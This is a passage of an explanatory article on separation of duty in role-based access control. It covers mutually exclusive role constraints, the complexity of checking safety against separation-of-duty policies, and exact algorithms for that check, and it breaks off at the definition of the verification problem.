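# Mutually exclusive roles and the difficulty of verifying separation-of-duty policies

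## Separation of duty, roles and what "computationally hard" means

Separation of duty is the security principle that no single person may carry out every step of a sensitive task. Its main purpose is to prevent fraud, but it also helps catch honest mistakes, because a second person handling the same transaction may notice them. Banks and armed forces used the principle long before computers, sometimes calling it the "two-man rule". When an organization runs its work through a computer system, applying the principle means checking whether the permissions held by any one person or small group let them do too much.

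The standard example comes from a 1987 paper on commercial security by David Clark and David Wilson. A company buys goods in four steps:

1. An employee orders the goods and records the details of the order.
2. An employee records the arrival of the supplier's invoice and verifies that it matches the order.
3. An employee verifies that the goods have arrived and that they match the invoice.
4. An employee authorizes payment to the supplier.

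A clerk who can perform all four steps of a purchase could order from a friend's firm, record a false invoice, confirm a delivery that never came, and authorize the payment. Giving each step to a different person would prevent this, but it may be stricter than the company needs. In *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, Li, Tripunitara and Bizri propose two looser requirements: the four steps together must take at least three people, and whoever orders the goods must not be able to authorize the payment. The person who orders the goods may then also record the invoice.

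The University System of Georgia's *Business Procedures Manual*, in a passage last modified in 2010, forbids giving one employee the authority to issue a purchase order, match the receiving evidence, match the vendor's invoice and authorize payment. Read literally, this bars only an employee who holds all four powers. Two employees could still split the powers and push a false purchase through together, and one employee could both order and pay if a colleague did the matching. The pair of requirements from Li and colleagues excludes both arrangements. A policy writer therefore has to decide which permissions are dangerous in combination and how many people it should take to assemble them.

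In the computer security literature, Li and colleagues trace separation of duty back to Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which called it "separation of privilege". Saltzer and Schroeder credited Roger Needham with observing in 1973 that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one, because no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Clark and Wilson used the principle more specifically, to keep a computer's records tied to the physical world. A computer can keep its records consistent with each other, but it can't check whether the goods they list are actually in the warehouse. Clark and Wilson therefore proposed splitting each operation into parts and having a different person perform each part.

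A system can enforce this in two ways. Under dynamic separation of duty, the system keeps a history of each purchase and refuses the payment step to whoever placed that order. Nash and Poland described such a policy from commercial practice. Under static separation of duty, the organization assigns permissions in advance so that no person, or no group below a certain size, holds the dangerous combination. The static approach needs no history, and the organization can check it before anyone acts. Li and colleagues study the static kind, and "separation-of-duty policy" will refer to that kind from here on.

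### Users, roles and permissions

Most large organizations use role-based access control, in which permissions belong to roles and people get them by joining roles. NIST, the US standards institute, traces its model of role-based access control to a 1992 paper by David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn. A model derived from that paper became an industry standard, INCITS 359, in 2004.

*Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) describes the parts of role-based access control. A permission is an approval to perform a particular action on a particular object. Crediting an account and debiting the same account, for example, are separate permissions. A role is a job function or job title. The user assignment records which users have which roles, and the permission assignment records which roles carry which permissions. Both are many-to-many: one person can have several roles,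 and several roles can carry the same permission. Roles make administration easier because people change jobs more often than the jobs themselves change. When an employee moves from the warehouse to accounting, an administrator edits only one or two lines of the user assignment. A user is normally a human being, but the paper notes that the concept can be extended to autonomous agents such as robots.

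Li and colleagues fit the four-step purchase into a small company with this permission assignment:

| Role | Permission it carries |
|---|---|
| Engineering | order goods |
| Quality | order goods |
| Warehouse | confirm receipt |
| Accounting | match the invoice |
| Finance | authorize payment |

Suppose Alice belongs to Warehouse and Finance, and Bob to Accounting and Quality. Alice can confirm receipt and authorize payment, and Bob can match invoices and order goods. Neither can complete a purchase alone, but together they hold all four permissions, which violates any policy that requires at least three people for a purchase.

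Roles can also form a role hierarchy, in which some roles are senior to others. Members of a senior role also belong to its junior roles and gain their permissions. In the example, all five roles are senior to a sixth, Employee, which has no permission of its own. If the company gave Employee a permission, such as reading the staff directory, Alice and Bob would both have it without any change to the user assignment. "Senior" here refers to inclusion, not rank, so an engineer is an employee with additional permissions.

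Administrators can declare two roles mutually exclusive, which means that no user may hold both. This is the usual tool for separation of duty in role-based systems. Sandhu and colleagues give the example of a cheque that requires both an accounting clerk and an account manager to issue. They also warn that role-based access control is policy-neutral, so a security officer can configure it to violate separation of duty as easily as to respect it.

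### What makes a problem hard

A computer can in principle determine whether a configuration respects a policy by trying every possibility, but the difficulty is how long that takes. Complexity theory studies how the work of solving a problem grows with the size of the input. A "problem" here is a yes-or-no question that applies to infinitely many inputs, each of which is called an instance. The usual measure of work is the worst case, which is the largest number of steps an algorithm takes on any instance of a given size.

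Theorists count an algorithm as fast if this number grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. They call that polynomial time, and P is the class of problems that have a polynomial-time algorithm. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, is much faster, because each extra item in the input doubles the work. For 60 items, n² is 3,600 steps, while 2ⁿ is more than 10¹⁸, which would take a machine that does a billion steps a second about 36 years. Ten more items would multiply that time by about a thousand, so a machine a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more items in the same time.

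Two model problems are enough to explain the rest. The first is satisfiability, or SAT. An instance consists of variables, each of which can be true or false, and clauses, each of which lists alternatives. The question is whether some setting of the variables makes at least one alternative true in every clause. Take two variables, a and b, and three clauses:

1. a or b
2. (not a) or b
3. a or (not b)

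Setting both variables to true satisfies all three clauses. Adding a fourth clause, "(not a) or (not b)", changes the answer to no, because each clause rules out a different one of the four possible settings. Anyone can check four settings by hand, but n variables have 2ⁿ settings.

The other model problem is set cover. An instance consists of a collection of items, some sets that each contain a few of the items, and a limit on how many sets can be chosen. The question is whether a choice within that limit can cover every item. Suppose a conference needs interpreters for Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Dutch, Estonian and Finnish, and can hire only two. Ana speaks the first four languages, Ben speaks Arabic, Bengali and Estonian, and Chloe speaks Chinese, Dutch and Finnish. Ben and Chloe together cover all six. The obvious shortcut of first hiring whoever speaks the most languages fails even with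 these three candidates, because hiring Ana leaves Estonian and Finnish uncovered, and no one else speaks both. With hundreds of candidates, the number of possible teams becomes enormous.

Finding a solution to either problem may take a long search, but anyone given a proposed setting or list of interpreters can check it in polynomial time. NP (short for "nondeterministic polynomial", not "non-polynomial") is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that can be checked in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, because one can check a "yes" answer by solving the problem from scratch.

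To compare the difficulty of two problems, theorists use reductions. A reduction is a fast recipe that translates any instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. SAT reduces to set cover as follows. Make one item for each variable and one for each clause. Then make two sets for each variable, one for "true" and one for "false", and put into each set the variable's own item together with every clause that this value satisfies. The budget is the number of variables. The SAT instance with three clauses becomes a set cover instance with a budget of two and these sets:

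| Set | Items it covers |
|---|---|
| a is true | a, clause 1, clause 3 |
| a is false | a, clause 2 |
| b is true | b, clause 1, clause 2 |
| b is false | b, clause 3 |

Covering item a requires one of the first two sets, and covering item b requires one of the last two. That uses up the budget, so any solution picks exactly one value for each variable. The chosen sets cover all the clauses exactly when those values satisfy them. Here the solution is "a is true" and "b is true". If the fourth clause were added, it would belong to both "false" sets, and no pair of sets would cover everything, just as no setting satisfied all four clauses.

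To show that a new problem is hard, one translates a known hard problem into it, not the other way round. For example, SAT reduces to set cover, so with a fast algorithm for set cover, one could solve SAT quickly by translating it into set cover first. Set cover is therefore at least as hard as SAT.

A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every problem in NP reduces to it. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that SAT is NP-complete, and reductions like the one above have since shown the same for set cover and many other problems. A fast algorithm for any of them would give fast algorithms for everything in NP. Nobody knows of such an algorithm, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

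Security questions tend to have short proofs for "no" answers rather than "yes" answers. An administrator who asks whether a system is safe is asking whether every possible arrangement is acceptable, so a single bad arrangement proves that the answer is "no". Problems whose "no" answers have short, quickly checkable proofs form the class coNP, and the coNP-complete problems are the hardest of them, by the same test of reductions. The coNP counterpart of SAT asks whether every setting of the variables makes the formula false. It takes just as long to decide as SAT, since swapping the yes and no answers turns an algorithm for one into an algorithm for the other. But an auditor who finds a flaw can write it down on one page for others to check, while one who finds no flaw may have no short proof that the system is safe.

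A hardness result concerns the worst instances as inputs grow, so some instances can still be solved quickly. A system with 12 roles has only 4,096 combinations of roles, and a computer can try them all almost instantly. Special cases of a hard problem can also be easy. SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm when each clause lists at most two alternatives, as in the example above, but becomes hard when clauses can list three. Sometimes the exponential growth in running time depends only on one quantity that stays small in practice. SAT solvers also do well on many large practical instances, which is why Li and colleagues translate their own problem into SAT after proving it hard. None of this guarantees that a given organization's instance will be easy. Judging that requires evidence about the instances organizations actually have, which a worst-case proof does not provide.

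The small purchasing company shows where such a problem might come from. Its administrators want nobody to be able both to order goods and to authorize payment, so they declare Engineering and Finance mutually exclusive. A program can check that rule quickly, one user at a time. But Quality also carries the permission to order goods, so an employee who belongs to Quality and Finance breaks no rule and can still authorize payment for their own orders. With five roles, a careful reader of the table can spot the gap, and the administrators can make Quality and Finance exclusive as well. An organization with several hundred roles, overlapping permissions and a long list of exclusions can't rely on someone spotting every gap. It needs a general way to determine whether its exclusion rules guarantee the policy behind them.

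## The difference between a separation-of-duty policy and a role exclusion constraint

The purchasing company's administrators wanted to ensure that nobody could both order goods and pay for them. This objective is a separation-of-duty policy. It concerns permissions, so it would make sense even in a company that didn't use roles. To enforce it, the administrators wrote a rule that nobody may belong to both Engineering and Finance. This rule is a role exclusion constraint, a mechanism that restricts role memberships. Whether it achieves the objective depends on which permissions the roles carry. Li and colleagues base their analysis on this distinction.

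The distinction is relative. Software has to implement an exclusion constraint by some lower-level means, so the constraint can look like an objective. A separation-of-duty policy can likewise look like a mechanism, because the company ultimately wants several people to take part in each actual purchase, and limiting who holds which permissions is one way to achieve this.

### The formal definitions

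Li and colleagues describe a role-based system by its state, which is a triple ⟨UA, PA, RH⟩. UA is the user assignment, a set of pairs of a user and a role. PA is the permission assignment, a set of pairs of a role and a permission. RH is the role hierarchy, a set of pairs of a senior role and a junior role. Write r ≥ s if r and s are the same role or if a chain of pairs in RH leads from r down to s. The state then determines two things about each user u:

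- roles(u) is the set of all roles s such that UA gives u some role r with r ≥ s.
- perms(u) is the set of all permissions that PA gives to at least one role in roles(u).

Permissions are bare labels in this model. Li and colleagues assume that holding one permission never implies holding another.

A separation-of-duty policy has the form ssod({p1, ..., pn}, k), where 1 < k ≤ n. A state is safe with respect to the policy if no group of fewer than k users together holds all n permissions. Equivalently, for every choice of users u1, ..., uk−1, the union of the permission sets perms(u1), ..., perms(uk−1) leaves out at least one of p1, ..., pn.

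The simplest policies have k = 2, which means that no single person may hold all the permissions the policy covers. The University System of Georgia's rule on the four purchasing powers is one example. Kuhn's 1997 paper *Mutual Exclusion of Roles as Means of Implementing Separation of Duty* proposes another, a safety condition under which no user may have every privilege that a task requires.

An exclusion constraint has the form smer({r1, ..., rm}, t), where smer stands for "statically mutually exclusive roles" and 1 < t ≤ m. A state satisfies the constraint if, for every user u, roles(u) contains fewer than t of the listed roles, counting both directly assigned and inherited roles. With two roles and t = 2, this is pairwise exclusion, which means no user may hold both.

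The notations look alike, but k counts users in a policy, while t counts roles in a constraint. Raising k makes a policy stricter, whereas lowering t makes a constraint stricter. A constraint applies to one user at a time, while a policy applies to every group of k−1 users, so constraints take much less computation to check. The definition of a constraint also does not use PA, so a program can confirm that everyone satisfies a constraint without knowing which permissions any role grants.

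A set of role exclusion constraints enforces a separation-of-duty policy, for a given permission assignment (PA) and role hierarchy (RH), if every user assignment that satisfies the constraints is safe under the policy. Constraints that enforce a policy may still forbid some user assignments that the policy would allow.

### The purchasing company in full

Li and colleagues formalize the two requirements for a purchase as

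- e1 = ssod({order, invoice, goods, payment}, 3)
- e2 = ssod({order, payment}, 2)

where "goods" is the permission to confirm receipt. The permission assignment is the one given earlier, in which Engineering and Quality both carry order and each of the other three permissions belongs to a single role. The company has three users:

| User | Assigned roles | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Warehouse, Finance | goods, payment |
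| Bob | Accounting, Quality | invoice, order |
| Carl | Engineering | order |

All three also belong to Employee through the hierarchy, which gives them no additional permissions. The state is safe with respect to e2, because only Alice can authorize payment and she can't order. It isn't safe with respect to e1, because two users, Alice and Bob, together hold all four permissions.

Three constraints rule this out:

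- c1 = smer({Accounting, Finance, Warehouse}, 2)
- c2 = smer({Finance, Engineering}, 2)
- c3 = smer({Finance, Quality}, 2)

Under c1, no user may belong to more than one of Warehouse, Accounting and Finance. Each of those roles is the only source of its permission, so no user can hold more than one of the goods, invoice and payment permissions. A group that holds all four permissions therefore has at least three members, as e1 requires. To violate e2, a user would have to be able to both order and pay, which requires belonging to Finance and to either Engineering or Quality. Constraints c2 and c3 forbid these two combinations. This argument doesn't depend on which users are assigned to which roles, so the three constraints together enforce both policies.

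The state in the table must therefore break at least one constraint, and it breaks c1, because Alice belongs to both Warehouse and Finance. (In both the 2004 conference version and the 2007 journal version of their paper, Li and colleagues write that she violates c1 by belonging to Warehouse and Accounting, but their own user assignment gives her Warehouse and Finance. The slip doesn't affect the conclusion.) Bob doesn't break any constraint, because Accounting is his only role in c1 and he isn't in Finance. To comply, the company could hire Dana for Finance and keep Alice in Warehouse. Bob could then still order goods and match the invoice, which the two policies were designed to permit, but he would need both Alice and Dana to complete a purchase.

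The constraints also forbid some harmless arrangements. Suppose Alice belonged to Warehouse and Accounting, Bob only to Finance, and Carl only to Engineering. Both policies would hold, since a purchase would require all three people and nobody could both order and pay, but Alice would still violate c1.

The company could instead restrict other combinations of roles. Li and colleagues show that if Engineering were the only role that could order, c1 could list any three of the four roles that a purchase would then need. One alternative is smer({Engineering, Accounting, Finance}, 2), which leaves Warehouse unrestricted. In the actual company, Quality can order too, so this constraint could not safely replace c1. Alice and Bob could each keep their two roles without violating the new constraint, c2 or c3, and could again complete a purchase alone. Adding smer({Quality, Accounting, Finance}, 2)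 prevents this. With these two constraints, order, invoice and payment always take three people, and c2 and c3 become redundant. Alice may keep both her roles, but Bob has to give up one of his. Both sets of constraints enforce the same policies, so the company cannot choose between them on the basis of the policies alone.

### What goes wrong when the constraint stands in for the policy

Much of the literature uses the same name for the policy and the constraint. ANSI's *Information Technology* (2004), the American standard for role-based access control, called exclusion constraints "Static Separation of Duty" relations. Li and colleagues objected in 2004 that such terms blur the line between objectives and mechanisms, and in the journal version of their paper they named two dangers of this confusion.

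Administrators may write constraints without recording what they are for. ANSI gives the example of an organization that lets no user hold three of the four roles in its purchasing function, but doesn't state what the organization is trying to prevent. Suppose each role carries one of the four purchasing permissions and no other role carries any of them. Two users with two roles each can then complete a purchase, and one of them may be able to both order and pay. If the organization wanted three people involved in every purchase, the constraint is too weak. If it only wanted to stop one person from doing everything, the constraint is stricter than necessary, since forbidding all four roles together would be enough. If it wanted to stop anyone from holding any three of the permissions, the constraint fits exactly. An auditor who finds only the constraint can't tell which of these is the case.

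The other danger arises even when the administrators knew what they wanted and chose the right constraints. Suppose the purchasing company has c1, c2 and c3, Dana works in Finance, and Carl belongs to both Engineering and Accounting, which the constraints allow. The company then decides that engineers should confirm the receipt of laboratory instruments, because warehouse staff can't tell whether the right model has arrived. An administrator adds one line to the permission assignment, giving Engineering the goods permission. Carl can now order, confirm receipt and match the invoice, and Dana can authorize payment, so the two of them can complete a purchase, which violates e1.

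Nobody's roles have changed, so everyone still satisfies every constraint, and a program that checks only the constraints will find no violation. Making Engineering and Accounting exclusive would enforce the policy again, but an administrator who had only the list of constraints would have no reason to add another. The administrator needs the written policy to notice that, after a change to the permission assignment, the constraints no longer enforce it.

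In 1997, Kuhn described how a user can gain an excluded role's privileges through other roles. Suppose roles P and Q are mutually exclusive and Q carries privileges b and c. If role R also carries b and role S carries c, a member of P can join R and S and gain both privileges without joining Q. Kuhn's strictest remedy, "complete exclusion", bars the privileges of a mutually exclusive role from appearing in any other role. He proved that this prevents any one user from holding all the privileges a task needs, provided that the organization has split those privileges between mutually exclusive roles.

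Complete exclusion would have blocked the change to Engineering, because the goods permission already belonged to Warehouse. But it would also prevent Engineering and Quality from both having the order permission, so the company would have to reorganize its roles before it could use the rule. Kuhn's proof covers only policies with k = 2, and Li and colleagues point out that it doesn't settle whether a particular set of constraints enforces a particular policy. Some policies cannot be enforced by any set of constraints, for instance when a single role has every permission the task needs.

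### A change of duties in the middle of a purchase

A static separation-of-duty policy describes the system at one moment, but a purchase may take weeks. If nobody's permissions change during the purchase, the policy does what the company wants. Each person must hold the permission for any step they perform, so the people involved together hold all four permissions in a single state, and e1 guarantees that there are at least three such people. This argument fails if permissions change during the purchase, because the people involved may have held their permissions at different times.

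Li and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, who has permission to order goods and places an order. An administrator then revokes that permission and gives him permission to authorize payments, and Bob pays for his own order. In the purchasing company, this would be an ordinary transfer from Quality to Finance, provided that Bob also left Accounting. He never holds both permissions at the same time, so he never violates e2 or c3. The company can therefore be in a safe state at every moment and still fail to achieve separation of duty for a particular purchase.

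Crampton (2003), in *Specifying and Enforcing Constraints in Role-Based Access Control*, had already described the same gap in general terms, where a user loses one role and then joins another that is exclusive with it. He concluded that enforcing a static constraint doesn't guarantee the corresponding historical constraint, which looks at what a user has done over time. He noted that a historical constraint could bar a user who has ever been assigned to the first role from joining the second, or bar a user who has ever activated the first role from activating the second. He thought the latter more likely to be useful. Either version would be harsh if applied to whole roles, because Bob could never work in Finance after working in Quality.

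Li and colleagues suggest gentler remedies, which differ between the two versions of their paper. In 2004 they proposed that an administrator should grant a user a permission only when that user has no part in any unfinished purchase. Bob would have to wait for his own orders to close before moving to Finance. In 2007 they instead proposed clearing the system of every unfinished purchase that involves a permission before revoking that permission from a user. Read literally, this would also hold up Carl's orders whenever Bob changed jobs, but unlike the 2004 rule, it doesn't require a record of who worked on which purchase. Both versions also allow the system to keep a history for just the affected purchases.

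Crampton's own remedy is a blacklist, which records what a user may no longer do instead of everything the user has done. When Bob places an order, the system adds paying for it to his blacklist. The entry stays when he moves to Finance, so he can pay for other people's orders but not his own. Once someone else has paid for the order, the system can delete the entry. This works well for e2, which involves two permissions, but it doesn't extend easily to larger sets. If nobody may use all three permissions in a set, then after a user has used one, there is no basis for choosing which of the other two to forbid. Forbidding both would be too strict, and Crampton wanted to avoid keeping a full record, which he expected to be too slow in large systems.

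Citing earlier work by Simon and Zurko, Crampton called static separation of duty unrealistic, arguing that it doesn't capture most of the controls organizations use. He offered no survey of organizations to support this, and Bob's case doesn't establish such a broad claim. The gap appears only when someone's permissions change during a purchase. A company that handles transfers carefully can close it and still rely on a static policy the rest of the time.

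### Exclusion that applies only within a session

Many role-based systems also support a weaker kind of exclusion that applies to sessions. A user who logs in starts a session and activates some or all of their assigned roles. In *A Critique of the ANSI Standard on Role Based Access Control*, Li, Byun and Bertino explain that the standard's static exclusion limits the roles a user may have, while its other kind limits the roles a user may activate in one session. ANSI calls this session rule "Dynamic Separation of Duty", which is easily confused with the dynamic separation of duty that Nash and Poland described. Their version relies on a history of each transaction, which the session rule does not keep.

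Suppose the company replaces c3 with a session rule for Quality and Finance, and Bob belongs to both roles. He starts a session, activates Quality, places an order and logs out. He then starts another session, activates Finance and authorizes payment for the order. He has followed the rule because he never had both roles active at once, but he has completed both of the steps that the company wanted to separate.

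Li and colleagues trace the failure to the way sessions work. Each session belongs to exactly one user, so a task that needs several people always takes several sessions. A limit within one session can't control how many people take part across all of them. ANSI's prose describes the rule as applying "within or across a user's sessions", but its formula examines each session separately. Even a rule covering all of a user's open sessions would only stop Bob from having both roles active at once. He could still use them one after the other.

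During his transfer, Bob satisfied the static policy at every moment, and the problem came from an administrator's change. In this case, the session rule doesn't enforce the policy. Bob violates e2 from the start, because perms(u) includes the permissions of all his assigned roles, whether or not he has activated them. A check of the static policy would have caught the problem before he placed any order.

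Kuhn had already noted that exclusion at run time gives a kind of safety only within a single user session, and suggested that it might suit organizations that can't divide privileges rigidly among their employees. Run-time exclusion more naturally supports the principle of least privilege, that people and programs should work with only the permissions their current task requires. Someone who has only the Quality role active can't authorize a payment by accident, and neither can a faulty program running in that session. ANSI gives least privilege as a reason for the rule.

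A session rule can sometimes prevent a conflict of interest. In ANSI's example, an employee may act as both a cashier and a cashier supervisor, and supervisors approve corrections to a cashier's open drawer. To become a supervisor, the employee must first drop the cashier role, which closes the drawer, so they can't approve corrections to their own open drawer. The rule works here because giving up the role also ends the transaction. A purchase order, however, stays open after Bob logs out, and he can pay it the next morning.

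## Checking whether a given role assignment is safe

To catch Bob before he placed an order, an auditor would check whether the company's current users, roles and permissions satisfy e1 and e2. This safety check determines whether a given state is safe under one or more separation-of-duty policies. It covers only current assignments; whether a set of constraints will keep every future assignment safe is a separate question. An organization could run the check before each change to its users or roles and refuse any change that would make the state unsafe.

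The purchasing company has only three users, who form three pairs, so the check takes seconds. One pair, Alice and Bob, violates e1. A large organization has far more groups to examine, and Li and colleagues proved that the safety check is coNP-complete in general.

### The proof

The first half of the proof shows that "no" answers have short, quickly checkable proofs. If a state is unsafe, an auditor can prove it by naming the violated policy and a group of k−1 users who together hold all n permissions the policy lists. Anyone can check this by combining those users' permissions.

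The second half translates set cover into the safety check. For an instance with budget B, the translation has three steps:

1. For each item, create a permission and a role that carries only that permission.
2. For each set, create a user and assign that user the roles for the items in the set.
3. Write a policy that lists all the permissions, with k = B + 1.

A state violates this policy if some k−1 = B users together hold every permission. Each user holds exactly the permissions for the items in one set, so the state is unsafe exactly when B of the sets cover all the items, which is when the answer to the set cover instance is "yes". The translation is quick, so checking safety is at least as hard as set cover.

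A policy must have k ≤ n, so the translation works only when the budget is smaller than the number of items. Otherwise, set cover is trivial because one can pick a set for each item, and the answer is "yes" unless some item belongs to no set.

Take the items 1, 2, 3 and 4, the sets {1,2}, {2,3} and {3,4}, and a budget of two. The policy is ssod({p1, p2, p3, p4}, 3), and the state has three users:

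| Set | User | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | Uma | p1, p2 |
| {2,3} | Victor | p2, p3 |
| {3,4} | Wendy | p3, p4 |

Uma and Wendy together hold all four permissions, so the state is unsafe. In the set cover instance, their sets, {1,2} and {3,4}, cover all four items within the budget. If Wendy gave up p3, the state would become safe because every pair of users would lack a permission: Uma and Wendy would lack p3, Uma and Victor would lack p4, and Victor and Wendy would lack p1. Wendy's set would shrink to {4}, and covering all four items would take all three sets.

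The translation uses no role hierarchy, and each permission belongs to a single role. The problem therefore stays coNP-complete without a hierarchy, as Li and colleagues point out. The proof would work equally well in a system that gave permissions directly to users, because the difficulty lies in choosing which users to combine. Adding a hierarchy doesn't make the check much harder, since a program can first "flatten" it by writing out every inherited membership and permission. Chen and Crampton (2009), in *Set Covering Problems in Role-Based Access Control*, note that this takes only polynomial time.

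The proof also relies on policies that grow with the set cover instance. An instance with 200 items and a budget of 50 becomes a policy with 200 permissions and k = 51. The purchasing company's e1 lists four permissions and has k = 3, and the theorem doesn't rule out a fast check for policies that small.

### Why exclusion constraints are easy to check

Checking whether a state satisfies a set of exclusion constraints is much simpler. For each constraint smer({r1, ..., rm}, t), a program goes through the users one at a time. Purdue University's *Constraints in Role Based Access Control*, a set of lecture slides, gives the work for each user in three steps:

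1. Compute the set of roles the user belongs to.
2. Intersect it with the roles listed in the constraint.
3. Check that the intersection has fewer than t roles.

Li and colleagues put the running time at O(Nu·Nr·M) for Nu users, Nr roles and M constraints, so it grows no faster than the product of the three numbers. This is polynomial, so the problem is in P. If the state already satisfies the constraints and an administrator gives one user a new role, only that user needs checking, which takes O(Nr·M) time. Suppose the purchasing company wants to add Bob, who already belongs to Accounting and Quality, to Finance. Checking Bob alone shows that he would violate both c1 and c3.

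The safety check is also easy when k = 2, since a program can collect each user's permissions and see whether they include the whole list. Li and colleagues give a running time of O(Nu(Nr + Np)), where Np is the number of permissions. For both roles and permissions, checking becomes hard at k = 3 because the program must then consider users in groups.

### Counting groups in a large bank

*The Role-Based Access Control System of a European Bank* (Schaad, Moffett and Jacob, 2001) gives realistic numbers from Dresdner Bank, which had 50,659 employees, about 40,000 of whom used its access control system. The bank defined a role as a combination of an official position, such as Group Manager, and a job function, such as financial analyst. Its 65 positions and 368 functions allowed 23,920 combinations, but only about 1,300 were in use. Ideally each employee had one role, but they could have up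 to four, for example when covering for a sick colleague.

The system had no sessions, so employees who logged in received the permissions of all their roles at once, which is also how a static policy counts permissions. For k = 2, a program would have to go through at most 160,000 role memberships, which is trivial.

For larger k, the straightforward method is to try every group of k−1 users. The table gives the number of groups among 40,000 users, and the time needed by a machine that examines a billion groups a second:

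| k | Size of each group | Number of groups | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 40,000 | less than a millisecond |
| 3 | 2 | about 8 × 10⁸ | 0.8 seconds |
| 4 | 3 | about 1.07 × 10¹³ | 3 hours |
| 5 | 4 | about 1.07 × 10¹⁷ | 3.4 years |

Li and colleagues correctly describe this method's running time as polynomial in the number of users and roles and exponential only in k, but the growth in k is steep. The number of groups grows roughly like Nu raised to the power k−1, so raising k by one can far more than double the work. At the bank, going from k = 3 to k = 4 multiplies it by about 13,000.

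If the bank already knows that its state is safe, it can check a new assignment with less work. Any new violation must involve the user who received the role, so the program needs to try only the groups that contain that user. For k = 4, there are about 8 × 10⁸ such groups, and checking them takes less than a second. For k = 5, there are about 10¹³, and checking them would take three hours for each new assignment.

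Most of these groups are irrelevant to any particular policy. *Direct Static Enforcement of High-Level Security Policies* (Wang and Li, 2007) presents an algorithm for a broader family of policies, which can also specify what kinds of people must take part. Before it searches, the algorithm discards every permission that the policy doesn't list and every user who holds none of the listed ones. If only 500 of the bank's 40,000 users held any of the listed permissions, about 21 million groups of three would remain, instead of ten trillion. The reduction depends on how widely the organization has distributed the permissions, and a policy that covers a common task may leave thousands of users to consider.

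The figure of 40,000 also omits some people whom a real check should include. Schaad and colleagues report that the bank had hundreds of consultants, temporary staff and freelancers at a time, and that administrators assigned applications to them directly rather than through roles. An exclusion constraint can't restrict someone who has no roles. A safety check can cover them if it counts all of a user's permissions, including those not obtained through roles, as Wang and Li do in their model.

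### A shortcut that misses violations

The safety check amounts to set cover, so one might try the quick approximate method that Chen and Crampton describe for that problem. This "greedy" algorithm first picks the user who holds the most listed permissions, then repeatedly adds the user who holds the most of those still missing, until the group holds them all. If the group has fewer than k users, it proves that the state is unsafe.

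However, finding a larger group does not show whether the state is safe. If the six languages in the interpreter example were permissions under a policy with k = 3, the greedy algorithm would start with Ana and end with a group of three, which the policy allows, and so miss the violation by Ben and Chloe. This mistake would cost a company hiring interpreters one extra salary, but in a security check it would mean accepting an unsafe state as safe.

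### Working through subsets of permissions

An exact method can avoid trying groups of users. If a policy lists ten permissions, each user holds one of only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible subsets of them, so the bank's 40,000 users fall into at most 1,024 types for this policy. Two users with the same subset are interchangeable, and including both in a group covers no more of the ten permissions than including one.

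Computer scientists have a standard method for set cover that exploits this, called dynamic programming: solve the smallest versions of a problem first, store the answers in a table, and use them to solve the larger versions. *Finding Large Set Covers Faster via the Representation Method*, a 2016 paper on faster algorithms for set cover, calls the method "folklore". Applied to the safety check, the table has one entry for each subset X of the n listed permissions. The entry m(X) is the smallest number of users who together hold every permission in X. The rules for filling in the table are:

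- m(∅) = 0, because it takes nobody to hold no permissions.
- For any other X, m(X) = 1 + the smallest value of m(X \ perms(u)), over all users u who hold at least one permission in X. Here X \ perms(u) means the permissions in X that u lacks.
- If no user holds any permission in X, m(X) is infinite.

The second rule works because any group that holds all of X must include someone with at least one permission in X. The others only have to supply the permissions in X that this person lacks. The table already contains the smallest number of people who can do that, because the program fills in smaller subsets first. The state is safe exactly when the entry for the full list is at least k.

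With Uma, Victor and Wendy, there are three ways to compute the entry for all four permissions:

| First member | Permissions still missing | Users needed for those | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uma | p3, p4 | 1 | 2 |
| Victor | p1, p4 | 2 | 3 |
| Wendy | p1, p2 | 1 | 2 |

The smallest total is two, which is less than k = 3, so the state is unsafe. If the program also records which user gave the smallest total for each entry, it can trace back through the table to find the group that makes the state unsafe, here Uma and Wendy.

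The program uses k only in the final comparison, so the same table works for every k. For a policy with ten permissions, the program computes 1,024 entries and tries at most 40,000 users for each, or about 41 million steps. If it first merges users who hold the same listed permissions, it needs only about a million. Checking the bank's policy with the table would take a fraction of a second, while trying every group of four would take years.

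The running time now grows exponentially with n. *The Set Cover Conjecture and Subgraph Isomorphism with a Tree Pattern* (2017) gives a running time of O(m·n·2ⁿ) for this kind of algorithm, where m is the number of sets, which here are users. At a billion steps a second and with 40,000 users, a policy with 20 permissions would take less than a minute, one with 30 about 12 hours, and one with 40 more than a year. Merging users would help in practice but gives no useful guarantee for long lists of permissions, since 20 permissions already have more than a million possible subsets.

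It is unclear how far anyone can improve on 2ⁿ. Nederlof (2026), in *An Invitation to "Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems"*, proves a bound of 2ⁿ times a polynomial in n by counting covers instead of building them up. *An algorithm for k-set cover* (2026) gives a faster algorithm for instances in which every set is small. For the safety check, that would mean no user holds more than a few of the listed permissions, and the advantage shrinks as that limit rises. According to the Set Cover Conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted, no base smaller than 2 will work for every limit on set size.

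An organization can use whichever exact method suits the policy. If each group or table lookup counts as one step, and no users are discarded or merged, the table takes fewer steps at the bank for policies with k = 3 and up to 14 permissions, or with k = 4 and up to 27. For a longer list with k = 3, checking every pair of users is still quick. The worst cases are policies with both a long list of permissions and a large k. A short list rules these out and also keeps k small, because k can't exceed the number of permissions, n, but a small k doesn't limit the length of the list.

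The table also makes it quick to check a new role. If the role expands a user's permissions to a set P, each entry m(X) becomes the smaller of its old value and 1 + m(X \ P), computed from the old table. For a ten-permission policy, this means 1,024 updates, however many users the bank has. Removing a role can't make a safe state unsafe, but the program must then rebuild the table. Otherwise it would still count permissions the user no longer holds, and might reject safe assignments.

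## Verifying that exclusion constraints enforce a policy

A safety check covers one user assignment, so an organization has to repeat it whenever someone gets a new role. If the organization knew that its exclusion constraints enforced the policy, it could skip these repeated checks and only make sure that each new assignment satisfied the constraints, which is quick. But someone first has to establish that the constraints do enforce the policy. This is the verification problem, which Li and colleagues define as follows:

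- The input consists of a permission assignment PA, a role hierarchy RH, a set of separation-of-duty policies and a set of exclusion constraints.
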